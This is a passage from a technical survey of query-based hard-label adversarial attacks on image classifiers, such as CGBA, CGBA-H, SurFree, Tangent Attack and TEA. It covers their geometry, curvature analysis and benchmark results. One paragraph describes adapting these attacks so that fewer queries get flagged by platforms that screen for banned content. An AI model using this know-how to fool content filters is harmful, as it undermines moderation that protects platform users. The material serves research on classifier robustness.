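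Iteration $t$ uses $N_t = N_0\sqrt{t}$ probes with $N_0 = 30$, which gives 30 probes in the first iteration, 60 in the fourth and 150 in the twenty-fifth. HopSkipJump's schedule also grows as $\sqrt{t}$ but starts at 100.

The estimate $\hat n$ and the direction $u$ from the source image to the boundary point span the search plane. CGBA describes a direction in this plane with a single number $m$:

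$$\hat\zeta(m) = \frac{\hat n + m\,u}{\|\hat n + m\,u\|_2}.$$

A large positive $m$ gives a direction close to $u$, and lowering $m$ turns it away from $u$. Let $\hat\psi$ be the angle between $\hat n$ and $u$, and let $v$ be the unit vector in the plane that is perpendicular to $u$ and on the same side as $\hat n$. Then $\hat n + m\,u$ has the component $\cos\hat\psi + m$ along $u$ and $\sin\hat\psi$ along $v$. For a search angle of $\theta$ from $u$, the ratio of these components must be $\cot\theta$, so

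$$m = \sin\hat\psi\,\cot\theta - \cos\hat\psi.$$

With this $m$, the direction simplifies to $\cos\theta\,u + \sin\theta\,v$, which no longer contains $\hat\psi$. The estimate therefore determines only the plane and the side of $u$ to search, as in the tangent step. The attack submits the point on SurFree's circle in this direction, at distance $d\cos\theta$.

CGBA first widens the angle, testing $90^\circ - 90^\circ/2^i$ for $i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ ($45^\circ$, $67.5^\circ$, $78.75^\circ$ and so on), until it finds a point that is not adversarial. The widening always ends because the circle leads to the source image. The attack then bisects the arc between that point and $x_b$. Each step finds the direction halfway between the two ends by adding their unit directions and rescaling the sum to length 1. The search stops when the two ends are within 0.0001 of each other.

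On the flat boundary used as the example for Tangent Attack, the best angle is $53.1^\circ$. The point at $45^\circ$ is adversarial and the one at $67.5^\circ$ is not. CGBA then bisects between $0^\circ$ and $67.5^\circ$ rather than between $45^\circ$ and $67.5^\circ$. This wastes one or two queries, few compared with the probes. At a distortion of 10, the bisection takes about 17 queries, so the first 1,000 queries cover roughly eleven iterations.

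Unlike SurFree, CGBA searches only the side of $u$ indicated by the estimated normal, and it can take a step of almost any size from the start.

About half of the queries in such an attack receive the source image's own label. On a platform that screens for banned content, each of these may count as a violation, which is far worse for the attacker than an ordinary query. Salmani and colleagues adapt CGBA, HopSkipJump and GeoDA to this setting. If a flagged query counts as $c$ ordinary ones, their search divides the interval in the ratio $1:c$ instead of halving it, with the test point nearer the adversarial end. They also move the probes slightly into the adversarial region, which makes flagged answers rarer, and give those answers more weight. At $c = 1{,}000$, ordinary bisection uses about 2.5 times as many queries as their search, counted this way.

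### Errors within the plane and outside it

GeoDA uses the same estimate but searches straight from the source image along $\hat n$. Suppose the boundary is flat, and let $\varepsilon$ be the angle between $\hat n$ and the boundary's normal within the plane. The closest adversarial point in the plane is at distance $d\cos\psi$, but the straight search meets the boundary at

$$\frac{d\cos\psi}{\cos\varepsilon}.$$

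An error of $20^\circ$ adds 6.4 per cent to the distance, $40^\circ$ adds 30.5 per cent, and $60^\circ$ doubles it. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\psi$, the straight search ends further away than the boundary point it started from. The arc search still ends at $d\cos\psi$ because its path doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$.

Neither search can correct a badly chosen plane. Let $D$ be the perpendicular distance from the source image to the full boundary, and let $\chi$ be the angle between the boundary's true normal $N$ and the plane. The arc search ends at a distance of $D/\cos\chi$ from the source image, and the straight search at $D/(\cos\chi\cos\varepsilon)$. With $\chi = 60^\circ$, the closest boundary point in the plane is twice as far from the source image as the closest boundary point overall.

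For large images, most of the error lies outside the plane. CGBA normally draws its probes from 9,408 low-frequency dimensions. With 30 probes, the formula of Li and colleagues gives a cosine of about 0.045 between the estimated and true normals, even if these dimensions contain the whole gradient. Suppose that $N^\top u$ has already reached 0.1, so the current distortion is $10D$. The straight search then ends at about $22D$, and the arc search at about $9.1D$. The out-of-plane angle of about $84^\circ$ limits both searches. The in-plane error of about $66^\circ$ makes the straight search's distortion about 2.4 times the arc search's.

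The straight search also discards earlier progress, because its result depends only on the newest estimate. In the example, GeoDA would need about 150 probes to match the current distortion. The arc search starts from $u$, which contains the alignment gained in earlier iterations, and adds to it.

### Curved boundaries in theory and in a one-step test

Reza and colleagues analyse a different advantage of the arc, assuming that the attacker knows the normal exactly but the boundary is curved. They put the source image at the origin of the search plane and model the boundary as the parabola

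$$y = \frac{x^2}{4p} + h.$$

The closest adversarial point is the vertex, at distance $h$. A smaller $p$ means a sharper bend. If the boundary is a straight line, both searches reach distance $h$.

At the other extreme, the line from the source image to the current boundary point only touches the parabola. Let $\delta$ be the angle between this line and the $x$-axis. The straight search along the exact normal then finds no boundary point at all if $\delta$ is more than $45^\circ$. At $45^\circ$ the current point is $(2h, 2h)$, with a distortion of $2.83h$. The straight search moves to $(-2h, 2h)$, at the same distance, and makes no progress. The arc search ends at $(-0.41h, 1.04h)$, with a distortion of $1.12h$, which is 60.3 per cent lower. (The last term of the printed equation for this point has the wrong sign, but the solution given is correct.)

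The arc search always finds a new boundary point in this model, because the arc first enters the adversarial region and ends at the source image. Reza and colleagues also solved the equations numerically for $h = 10$, several values of $p$ and angles of $30^\circ$, $45^\circ$, $60^\circ$ and $80^\circ$. The arc search did better in every case, with the largest gains on sharply curved boundaries.

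The arc search improves only slightly on the straight search when the bend is moderate. With $p = 5h$ and $\delta = 45^\circ$, the current distortion is $1.49h$. The straight search reduces it to $1.006h$ and the arc search to $1.001h$. Curvature is therefore unlikely to explain much of CGBA's advantage in untargeted attacks, where boundaries are fairly flat. Errors in the estimated normal probably matter more. The model covers only boundaries that bend away from the source image.

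Reza and colleagues compared the searches on a real network, ResNet50, using 1,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they estimated the normal at the first boundary point with varying numbers of queries, then ran both searches in the same plane from the same estimate, so any difference in the results came from the path alone. More queries helped both searches, and the arc search gave clearly lower distortions at every query count. The test covers only one step, so it doesn't measure how the advantage builds up over a full attack.

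### What an inaccurate normal still contributes

Sun measured how far the estimated normal is from the true normal within the search plane. The test used a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, 100 pairs of images and 20 iterations per attack. After each ordinary estimate, Sun projected 100 random perturbations onto the plane and used them to estimate the normal again. In two dimensions, 100 perturbations typically determine a normal to within about 7 degrees, so most of the difference between the two estimates is error in the ordinary one.

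The last column of the table applies the flat-boundary formula to Sun's angles.

| Initial probes $N_0$ | Difference between the estimates | Extra distance for a straight search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.3° | 50% |
| 20 | 43.3° | 37% |
| 30 | 40.4° | 31% |
| 40 | 37.7° | 26% |

Sun labels the differences as mean squared errors but gives them in degrees, so they are probably typical angles. Quadrupling the initial number of probes reduces the angle by only about 11 degrees. The errors are probably larger on ImageNet because its images have more dimensions. Sun reduced each side of the image by a factor of 4, which leaves 192 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 image and would leave 49 times as many for an ImageNet image.

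Sun concludes that an attack can hardly use the estimate's angle within the plane. This doesn't count against CGBA, which doesn't need that angle. The estimate helps CGBA by determining which plane to search, and a rough calculation shows how much it helps.

In the flat-boundary calculation for SurFree, a random plane raises the squared alignment between $u$ and the normal by about $1/m$ while the alignment is still low. By the formula of Li and colleagues, a plane chosen with $B$ probes raises it by about $0.64B/m$, so one CGBA plane with 30 probes raises it about as much as 19 random planes. CGBA uses around 50 queries for that plane, including the arc search, whereas SurFree needs between 110 and 190 queries for 19 planes. This comparison assumes that both attacks use the same dimensions and that the normal is spread evenly over them. Under those conditions, CGBA needs fewer queries because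 each probe adds a little information about a new direction with one query, while SurFree needs six to ten queries to search that direction separately.

More initial probes may also lead to planes where the boundary is flatter. Sun compared 300 curvature measurements for each value of $N_0$, all at distortions between 1 and 2. The mean logarithm of the curvature fell from 1.79 with 10 initial probes to 1.49 with 40. The four groups differed by a statistically significant amount ($p = 0.002$), but the difference was small compared with the standard deviation of about 1.1 within each group.

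### Fewer dimensions help CGBA more than SurFree

Reza and colleagues varied the number of low-frequency dimensions available to CGBA and SurFree in untargeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images. A reduction factor of $f$ divides each side of the array of DCT coefficients by $f$ and leaves $3 \times (224/f)^2$ dimensions. Each pair in the table gives the median distortion for SurFree, then for CGBA.

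| Factor $f$ | Dimensions | 1,000 queries | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 84,672 | 8.93 / 10.49 | 4.79 / 4.09 | 2.57 / 2.07 | 1.62 / 1.19 |
| 2 | 37,632 | 8.44 / 7.02 | 4.42 / 3.06 | 2.65 / 1.59 | 1.58 / 0.96 |
| 4 | 9,408 | 9.88 / 5.29 | 5.26 / 2.42 | 3.02 / 1.49 | 1.71 / 0.88 |
| 8 | 2,352 | 9.29 / 4.72 | 4.86 / 2.35 | 2.85 / 1.43 | 1.73 / 1.05 |
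| 12 | about 1,000 | 10.42 / 4.81 | 4.72 / 2.39 | 2.89 / 1.65 | 1.71 / 1.41 |

At 1,000 queries, raising $f$ from $4/3$ to $4$ halves CGBA's distortion. Under the formula of Li and colleagues, this change can improve the cosine up to threefold if the smaller subspace keeps the whole gradient. At 10,000 queries, CGBA does worst with $f = 12$, probably because it has come close to the best image that such smooth changes can produce. SurFree's results hardly depend on $f$, and it may still be too far from that limit after 10,000 queries for the limit to matter.

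Reza and colleagues write that CGBA significantly outperforms SurFree in all cases, but in their table SurFree did better with the mildest dimension reduction and 1,000 queries, reaching 8.93 compared with CGBA's 10.49. CGBA's advantage at low query counts therefore depends on reducing the dimensions enough.

The claim that SurFree does best at $f = 2$ is also uncertain. The four SurFree medians in that row exactly match those in the paper's main test on ResNet50, which used 1,000 images. The row may therefore come from a different set of images than the rows around it, and the small differences between them may mean little.

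The flat-boundary calculation doesn't explain why only CGBA benefits so much. Reducing the number of dimensions increases the typical component of the normal by the same factor for random and estimated directions, so SurFree should have improved too. Reza and colleagues offer no explanation, and the two attacks differ in other ways, including SurFree's limit on the size of each step.

### Latent Geometric Chords: the same search in a compressed space

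Latent Geometric Chords (LGC), which Khine and colleagues introduced in May 2026, replaces the low-frequency subspace with a representation learned by a neural network. It uses an autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder $E$ compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent vector, and the decoder $G$ reconstructs the image from it. LGC encodes the source image as $z_s = E(x_s)$ and runs CGBA in the latent space, including the probes, the plane and the semicircle between $z_s$ and the current boundary point. The probe schedule again starts at 30.

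For each latent vector $z$, the attack submits the image

$$x_s + G(z) - G(z_s),$$

with pixel values clipped to the permitted range. The decoder's reconstructions are slightly blurred, but subtracting $G(z_s)$ removes most of this error, and $z = z_s$ gives back the source image exactly. When Khine and colleagues submitted $G(z)$ directly instead, the images were blurred and had distorted colours.

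In the latent search, every point on the semicircle is at least as close to $z_s$ as the current boundary point, but only in latent distance. The decoder is nonlinear, so the submitted images don't lie on a circle, and a step that shortens the latent distance can increase the distortion in pixels. The result that the arc ends at the closest adversarial point now requires the boundary to be flat in the latent space.

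Khine and colleagues also argue that the method doubles the number of dimensions available to the attack. They prove that for a $k$-dimensional latent space, the set of all differences $G(z) - G(z')$ has at most $2k$ dimensions. This is only an upper limit, and it applies when both latent vectors can vary. LGC keeps $z_s$ fixed, so its possible changes form a shifted copy of the decoder's outputs, which has at most $k$ dimensions.

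The researchers compared the attacks on 200 ImageNet images per network. They measured visual quality with SSIM, which compares local image structure (1 for identical images), and LPIPS, which compares the images' neural network features (0 for identical images). The table shows results for untargeted attacks, with CGBA first in each pair and LGC second. ViT is a vision transformer.

| Network | Queries | Median distortion | Mean SSIM | Mean LPIPS |
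|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1,000 | 19.86 / 4.54 | 0.682 / 0.977 | 0.342 / 0.049 |
| ResNet50 | 10,000 | 5.32 / 1.77 | 0.892 / 0.997 | 0.147 / 0.015 |
| VGG16 | 1,000 | 9.02 / 9.13 | 0.824 / 0.949 | 0.212 / 0.089 |
| VGG16 | 10,000 | 1.41 / 2.46 | 0.970 / 0.996 | 0.059 / 0.012 |
| ViT | 1,000 | 10.10 / 8.85 | 0.827 / 0.956 | 0.225 / 0.079 |
| ViT | 10,000 | 1.40 / 2.88 | 0.993 / 0.996 | 0.019 / 0.010 |

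LGC has better visual scores in every row, including those where its distortion is higher. On ResNet50, it reached a lower median distortion with 1,000 queries than CGBA did with 10,000. On VGG16 and ViT, CGBA had the lower median distortion at 10,000 queries, perhaps because LGC's decoder can't produce the fine changes needed for the closest adversarial image.

The saving on ResNet50 depends on an unusually weak result for CGBA. CGBA's median distortion at 10,000 queries is 5.32 here, worse than HopSkipJump's 3.41, whereas Reza and colleagues reported 0.86 in their own tests. Both papers give the same reduction factor, initial number of probes and probe size, but the images differ and the network weights may too, so the figures aren't directly comparable. However, CGBA's original result is also lower than LGC's 1.77. At 1,000 queries, LGC's 4.54 is better than the 6.03 that Reza and colleagues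 reported, so LGC's advantage in distortion may be limited to small query budgets.

LGC also requires an extra model, for which Khine and colleagues used a publicly available autoencoder based on VGG16 and trained on ImageNet. The attacker doesn't have to train it to imitate the target classifier, and it worked on photographs of places and faces without retraining. The choice of autoencoder affects the result. In untargeted attacks on ViT, one based on ResNet-50 gave a mean LPIPS of 0.018 at 10,000 queries, compared with 0.010 for the VGG16 version.

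For targeted attacks, LGC may also need gradients from a classifier, which a hard-label attacker can't obtain from the target. LGC encodes an image of the target class, after a correction for the source image's reconstruction error. If the resulting starting point misses the target class, the attack adjusts the latent vector with up to 50 steps of Adam, a gradient-based optimiser, to reduce a classification loss. The description of this step doesn't name the classifier that supplies the gradients. If it was the target itself, the targeted results, such as a mean distortion of 12.85 on ResNet50 at 10,000 queries compared with 77.88 for CGBA, would not be pure hard-label results. A separate substitute classifier would avoid this problem, but the attacker would then need a second extra model.

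## Curved boundaries and targeted attacks

CGBA does much better than HopSkipJump in untargeted attacks, but it starts out worse in targeted ones. On ResNet50, Reza and colleagues measured a median targeted distortion of 78.99 for CGBA after 1,000 queries, compared with 64.27 for HopSkipJump. They attribute this to the shape of the adversarial region. An untargeted attack on ImageNet can aim for any of 999 wrong classes, which together form a large region whose boundary looks almost straight in the search plane. The region of a single target class is often narrow, and its boundary curves around it.

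To show the difference, Reza and colleagues traced the boundary for five images in untargeted attacks and five pairs of images in targeted ones. They used 400 queries to estimate the normal at the first boundary point, then rotated the search direction towards the normal in steps and located the boundary in each direction. The untargeted traces curve gently, while the targeted ones curve sharply around a narrow adversarial region.

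### How a narrow region stops the arc

The parabola that Reza and colleagues use as a model boundary illustrates the problem. Suppose its vertex, the closest adversarial point, is at a distance of 10 from the source image, and the line from the source image to the current boundary point is tangent to the parabola, at $80^\circ$ to the $x$-axis. The current distortion is then 20.3, and the adversarial region is only about 7 wide at the height of the current boundary point.

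CGBA tests the point at $45^\circ$ on its arc, which is not adversarial, and bisects back towards the current boundary point. The arc crosses the region sideways, and the search ends at $20^\circ$, where the arc meets the opposite wall far above the vertex. The distortion there is 19.1.

The same happens in any narrow region. An arc search that ends at angle $\gamma$ moves the boundary point by $d\sin\gamma$ and reduces the distortion from $d$ to $d\cos\gamma$. If the region is only $w$ wide where the arc crosses it, $\sin\gamma$ is about $w/d$ and the relative reduction is roughly $\tfrac12(w/d)^2$, so halving the width cuts the reduction to a quarter.

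SurFree follows the same kind of arc, so narrow regions should slow it down too. Ma and colleagues treat it as an untargeted attack only, as do Reza and colleagues, who cite them, although the SurFree paper describes how to start a targeted attack. That start should work, because the circle search does not depend on which labels count as success, but neither later paper includes SurFree in its targeted comparisons.

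### CGBA-H: a smaller angle, then a straight line

CGBA-H keeps CGBA's probes, plane and arc but no longer follows the arc to the boundary. Let $\hat\psi$ be the angle between the estimated normal and the line to the current boundary point. The attack tests the points on the arc at

$$\theta_i = \frac{\hat\psi}{2^i}, \qquad i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

and stops at the first adversarial one. From there it runs a binary search straight towards the source image.

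In the parabola example, the exact normal is perpendicular to the line to the source image, so $\hat\psi = 90^\circ$ and the attack tests $45^\circ$, $22.5^\circ$ and $11.25^\circ$. The third point is adversarial, and the straight search from it ends at a distortion of 10.04. The example favors the straight search because the line at $11.25^\circ$ happens to run almost along the parabola's axis. Still, a straight search that starts well inside a narrow region runs along the region's length, while the arc cuts across it.

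On a flat boundary, CGBA-H is somewhat less accurate than CGBA. Suppose the distortion is 10 and the best angle is $53.1^\circ$, so that CGBA would reach the optimum of 6. If the estimated normal is perpendicular to the line to the source image, CGBA-H succeeds at $45^\circ$ and ends at 6.06. If the estimate is exact, its first test is at only $26.6^\circ$ and it ends at 6.71. The better estimate gives a worse step here because CGBA-H depends on the estimated angle, which CGBA ignores. In practice, the estimated normal is usually close to perpendicular to that line.

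Tangent Attack also tests points on this arc before its straight search, but it sets the angle through its radius $R$, with $\sin\theta = R/d$. It halves $R$ instead of the angle, starting from $R = d/\sqrt t$, which shrinks as the iteration number $t$ grows. CGBA-H returns to half the estimated angle in every iteration. The table applies when the estimated normal is perpendicular to the line.

| Attack | First test | Second | Third | Fourth |
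|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGBA-H, any iteration | 45° | 22.5° | 11.3° | 5.6° |
| Tangent Attack, iteration 4 | 30° | 14.5° | 7.2° | 3.6° |
| Tangent Attack, iteration 25 | 11.5° | 5.7° | 2.9° | 1.4° |

Late in an attack, CGBA-H can still take a large step if the region allows it, but it runs a few failed tests when the region doesn't.

### Targeted results

Reza and colleagues attacked four ImageNet networks with 1,000 pairs of images each, starting every attack from the same random image of the target class. They ran the geometric attacks and AHA (Adaptive History-driven Attack), which uses the average of its past queries to decide where to draw new random samples. Each entry gives the median distortion at 1,000 queries, then at 20,000.

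| Attack | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ResNet101 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 64.27 / 7.99 | 65.10 / 7.13 | 68.80 / 9.45 | 61.84 / 8.34 |
| Tangent Attack (semi-ellipsoid) | 63.09 / 7.87 | 61.97 / 7.13 | 62.59 / 8.96 | 49.82 / 8.55 |
| AHA | 56.55 / 8.23 | 55.40 / 8.34 | 56.47 / 8.94 | 43.06 / 5.74 |
| CGBA | 78.99 / 5.38 | 80.13 / 4.91 | 73.17 / 6.13 | 60.03 / 5.48 |
| CGBA-H | 56.01 / 4.03 | 52.82 / 3.67 | 55.69 / 4.52 | 42.52 / 4.83 |

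CGBA-H has the lowest median in every column. At 1,000 queries it is barely ahead of AHA, and the images are still badly distorted, since a median of 56.01 means a typical change of about 37 grey levels out of 255. By 20,000 queries the typical change on ResNet50 is under 3 levels, and the median is half that of HopSkipJump. CGBA passes HopSkipJump on ResNet50 only at around 10,000 queries.

HopSkipJump and Tangent Attack drew their probes from the full pixel space in this test, while CGBA and CGBA-H used 9,408 low-frequency dimensions. The smaller subspace probably doesn't explain CGBA-H's early lead, because in a separate test on 100 pairs, its median at 1,000 queries stayed between 55.3 and 57.9 whether it used 84,672 dimensions or about 1,000. The subspace mattered more at 10,000 queries, where the medians ranged from 9.57 to 15.94.

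On CIFAR-10, where every attack used the full pixel space, CGBA-H's median at 1,000 queries was 24 per cent lower than Tangent Attack's on one network and 28 per cent lower on the other. But Tangent Attack started with 100 probes per estimate and CGBA-H with 30, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule for choosing the angle.

On CIFAR-10, CGBA had overtaken CGBA-H by the 7,500-query mark on one network and by the 15,000-query mark on the other. Reza and colleagues suggest that this happens because each target region is wider when there are only ten classes, and because the boundary looks flatter as the boundary point gets closer to the source image. The choice between the two matters less in untargeted attacks on ImageNet, where CGBA-H was usually slightly ahead at 1,000 queries (5.78 against 6.03 on ResNet50) and slightly behind at 20,000 (0.62 against 0.59).

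### Starting closer to the source image

A good choice of starting image can save a targeted attack hundreds of queries. Ma and colleagues compared three choices for Tangent Attack and found that the target-class image nearest to the source image worked better than a random one or the furthest one. Finding the nearest image requires a collection of target-class images but no queries.

Reza and colleagues use queries to choose among target-class images. They find the boundary on the line from the original image to one target-class image and record its distance from the original. For each further image, they query a single point at that distance in the new direction. They drop the image if the point is not adversarial; otherwise, they run a binary search along the new line and keep the shorter distance.

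With one random image, the first boundary point was at a distance of about 85 from the source image and took about 20 queries to find. Trying 50 images reduced the distance by more than 30 and took about 110 more queries. This is about the expected number, since each of the 49 extra images needs one query, and in a random order only three or four of them should beat the best so far and trigger a binary search. From a single random start, CGBA-H needs nearly 1,000 queries to get as close. The better start also made both CGBA and CGBA-H converge faster afterwards.

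TEA, the Targeted Edge-informed Attack from *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, gets a similar head start from one target-class image. It assumes that a network recognises an object largely by its edges. A Sobel filter, which measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, marks the edges of the target image. The attack shifts the other pixels towards the source image in growing steps until the label changes. It then picks small patches where the two images still differ a lot, moves them towards the source image, and keeps each change that preserves the target label. After 25 failures in a row, typically after 550 to 600 queries, this search stops and CGBA-H continues from the resulting image.

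TEA does not use the boundary's geometry before the handover. It needed an average of 251 queries across four networks to cut the distance between the two original images by 60 per cent, while AHA, the next fastest, needed 845. On ResNet50, TEA's median distortion was 53.0 after 300 queries, while the 50-image search reached roughly the same level after 130. An attacker with many target-class images may therefore do as well without TEA, though the two tests used different image pairs.

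The head start fades as the query count rises. These are the medians on ResNet50, with TEA followed by CGBA-H in the last row.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 52.1 | 18.4 | 6.4 |
| CGBA-H | 58.8 | 22.8 | 4.2 |
| TEA, then CGBA-H | 41.1 | 18.3 | 4.0 |

On ResNet101 and ViT, CGBA-H alone was slightly ahead at 20,000 queries. This study's figures for CGBA and CGBA-H are close to those of Reza and colleagues, which supports both sets. However, the study's HopSkipJump baseline looks faulty because its median on ResNet50 after 20,000 queries was 79.6, ten times what Reza and colleagues found.

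More reference images also help when distortion is measured as the largest change to any pixel value. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) restricts the search to directions that change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. It derives such a direction from a target-class reference image by keeping only the sign of each difference from the source image. This discards so much information that the direction may never reach the target class. GuidedRay therefore makes many variants of the reference image by rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise, and tests the direction from each with a single query. Once a direction succeeds, the attack flips blocks of its signs and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer.

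On ImageNet, with a distortion limit of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2 per cent of images within 5,000 queries, compared with 35.5 per cent for HopSkipJump and 33.3 per cent for Tangent Attack. With 30 reference images, GuidedRay succeeded on 77.4 per cent. Yuan and colleagues did not give the other attacks additional references or run CGBA-H, and their results cannot be compared with the medians above because they measured distortion differently. Some of their figures on the search for a first direction conflict. On ImageNet, a scan of 200 distances along directions from target-class images reached the target class in 10.1 per cent of cases, yet the single-query test accepted 47.2 per cent of such directions.

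### Estimating the bend from two boundary points

CGBA-H allows for a curved boundary without measuring its curvature. Sun's dynamic curvature estimation, which adds one search to each CGBA iteration, does measure it. SurFree's optional interpolation also corrects for curvature, but it fits a parabola to three distances, whereas Sun fits a circle.

If the source image is at the origin of the search plane and distances are scaled so that the old distortion is 1, the old boundary point is at $(1, 0)$. If CGBA's arc search ends at angle $\gamma$, the new boundary point is at distance $\cos\gamma$ from the source. Infinitely many circles pass through these two points. A very large circle represents an almost straight boundary, and a small one represents a sharp bend.

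Any such circle has its centre $(x_0, y_0)$ on the perpendicular bisector of the two points, which is the line

$$y_0 = \tan\gamma\,\left(x_0 - \tfrac12\right).$$

The point of the circle nearest to the source image lies on the line from the source image to the centre. If $\theta$ is the angle of that line, $y_0 = x_0\tan\theta$, and the two equations together give

$$x_0 = \frac{\tan\gamma}{2(\tan\gamma - \tan\theta)}, \qquad y_0 = x_0\tan\theta.$$

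Each angle $\theta$ between 0 and $\gamma$ therefore belongs to one circle. Substituting the centre into the equation of the circle gives the distance $r$ of its nearest point:

$$(\tan\gamma\cos\theta - \sin\theta)\,r^2 - r\tan\gamma + \sin\theta = 0.$$

The smaller solution for $r$ traces a path from the end of the arc, at $\theta = \gamma$, down to the source image. Sun runs a binary search along this path. If the boundary really is a circle, the search stops at its closest point, and the angle found there also gives the curvature, which is 1 divided by the circle's radius:

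$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(x_0 - 1)^2 + y_0^2}}.$$

Take $\gamma = 60^\circ$ and suppose that the search stops at $\theta = 30^\circ$. The equation becomes $r^2 - 1.732\,r + 0.5 = 0$, with the solutions 0.366 and 1.366, the nearest and furthest points of the circle. The centre is at $(0.75, 0.433)$ and the radius is 0.5, so the curvature is 2. The arc search alone would have ended at a distance of $\cos 60^\circ = 0.5$, which is 37 per cent further away than the closest point. (The old boundary point lies on the far side of this circle, so a plain binary search from there towards the source image would also have reached 0.5.)

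The method detects curvature only where the boundary bulges towards the source image. If the boundary bends the other way, the path leaves the adversarial region immediately and the search stops near $\theta = \gamma$. The estimate is then close to zero, as for a flat boundary. Estimates also become unreliable near local minima, which are boundary points from which no small move brings the image closer to the source. Sun therefore drops all curvatures above 1,000.

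### The measured curvatures

Sun used 50 pairs of images to compare targeted and untargeted attacks on a standard classifier for each dataset, and averaged the logarithm of the curvature within each range of distortion. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but it can't be 10, because some averages are above 3, the base-10 logarithm of the cut-off at 1,000. The last column assumes natural logarithms.

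| Dataset and distortion | Targeted, mean log | Untargeted, mean log | Ratio of curvatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0–1 | −1.66 | −2.38 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, 1–2 | −0.63 | −1.77 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2–3 | 0.18 | −1.19 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, 3–4 | 1.17 | −0.82 | 7 |
| ImageNet, 0–10 | 2.23 | −0.67 | 18 |
| ImageNet, 10–20 | 2.43 | 0.12 | 10 |
| ImageNet, 20–30 | 2.93 | −0.37 | 27 |
| ImageNet, 30–40 | 3.24 | −0.89 | 62 |

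The targeted boundary is more curved in every row, and the gap is far larger on ImageNet. A mean log of 3.24 corresponds to a curvature of about 25, or a circle whose diameter is 0.08 of the old distortion. Two points on the circle can't be further apart than that, so an arc search across it can turn by at most $4.6^\circ$ and reduce the distortion by at most 0.3 per cent. This explains why CGBA makes so little progress early in a targeted attack. In Sun's own test, CGBA's mean distortion fell somewhat faster, by roughly 1 per cent per iteration, probably because occasional wide regions account for most of the reduction.

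These curvatures are relative to the current distortion, which helps explain why Reza and colleagues remark that the boundary looks flatter from nearby. On ImageNet, the relative curvature falls from about 25 in the 30–40 distortion range to 9 in the 0–10 range. Multiplying the relative radius by the middle of each range gives a radius of about 1.4, 1.3, 1.3 and finally 0.5 in ordinary units. As the attack closes in, the arc becomes smaller, so the same bend affects it less, even though the boundary itself doesn't become flatter.

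In Sun's test of different probe counts on the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the mean log at distortions between 1 and 2 was 1.51 with 30 initial probes. The table above lists −0.63 for targeted attacks in the same range, although the settings should be the same. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which makes the absolute values less trustworthy.

### CDBA and the problem of local minima

CDBA uses the estimate in an attack. A second search in every plane would take too many queries, so CDBA first runs the arc search with a tolerance 1,000 times looser than the final one. It then tests one point on the curved path, at the same distance from the source image as the non-adversarial end of the remaining arc. If that point is adversarial, the boundary bends enough to be worth following, and the attack continues along the curved path. Otherwise, it finishes the arc search as CGBA would.

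Sun also found that following the path all the way sometimes led into a local minimum and slowed later iterations. A step parameter $\alpha$ limits this by replacing the angle $\theta$ with $\gamma - \alpha(\gamma - \theta)$. With $\alpha = 1$ the attack follows the original path, and smaller values keep it closer to the direction where the arc ended. The table shows mean targeted distortions for 100 pairs of images on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50.

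| Attack | 250 queries | 500 queries | 750 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGBA | 96.93 | 94.11 | 91.63 | 89.05 |
| CGBA-H | 82.78 | 74.13 | 68.60 | 63.91 |
| CDBA, α = 1 | 81.72 | 73.86 | 68.37 | 64.23 |
| CDBA, α = 0.75 | 82.25 | 73.85 | 67.69 | 62.78 |

The best version of CDBA ends with a mean 1.8 per cent below that of CGBA-H. Sun reports no spread for these means, and with 100 pairs a difference of this size could be chance. At $\alpha = 1$ the attack is slightly worse than CGBA-H after 1,000 queries. In a separate CIFAR-10 test of reductions per iteration, though, the full path did better than CGBA-H and better than $\alpha = 0.5$ or 1.5. Finding a closer point in each plane evidently doesn't guarantee a better attack, since it takes extra queries and may leave the image somewhere hard to improve on.

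CGBA-H also has trouble with local minima. According to the TEA paper, it doesn't explore again once it gets stuck in a narrow region, so its results are unpredictable from run to run. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *TtBA*. Their Two-third Bridge Attack also estimates the normal and mixes it with the current direction. A binary search finds the weight $k$ at which the new direction meets the boundary at the same distance as the old one. The attack then uses two thirds of that weight.

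On a flat boundary, the best direction lies between two directions of equal distance, so some intermediate weight must improve on both. The two-thirds figure is empirical. The attack also tries to detect and escape local optima. Liu and colleagues describe the detection as based on curvature, which fits Sun's finding that extreme curvature estimates cluster around local minima. Wang, Zuo and colleagues report better results than earlier targeted and untargeted attacks on most of the datasets and networks they tried.

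### Smoother or more curved?

Unlike Reza and colleagues, Ma and colleagues expect smoother boundaries around a target class, because its regions are narrower and more scattered. Their evidence is indirect. On ImageNet, the hemisphere version of Tangent Attack does slightly better than the semi-ellipsoid version in targeted attacks and slightly worse in untargeted ones.

Sun's measurements contradict them in all eight ranges of distortion, and so do the boundary traces. The comparison of hemisphere and semi-ellipsoid is also a weak test of curvature. On ImageNet the two versions usually differed by less than 2 per cent, and on CIFAR-10 the semi-ellipsoid also did better in several of the targeted comparisons. The shapes are nearly the same at $r = 1.1$. If the target region is much narrower than the first radius, both versions halve the radius several times and then test almost the same points.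 The evidence therefore suggests that targeted boundaries are more curved, at least at the scale of these attacks' steps.

### Does adversarial training flatten the boundary?

The two groups also disagree about adversarial training, a defence that trains a network on adversarial examples. Reza and colleagues suggest that it flattens the boundary, citing a 2019 study of curvature. Ma and colleagues write that it can increase the curvature considerably through robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. They cite a 2021 paper by Zhang and others on a modified form of adversarial training.

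Both papers tested their attacks on defended networks, and each took its results as support:

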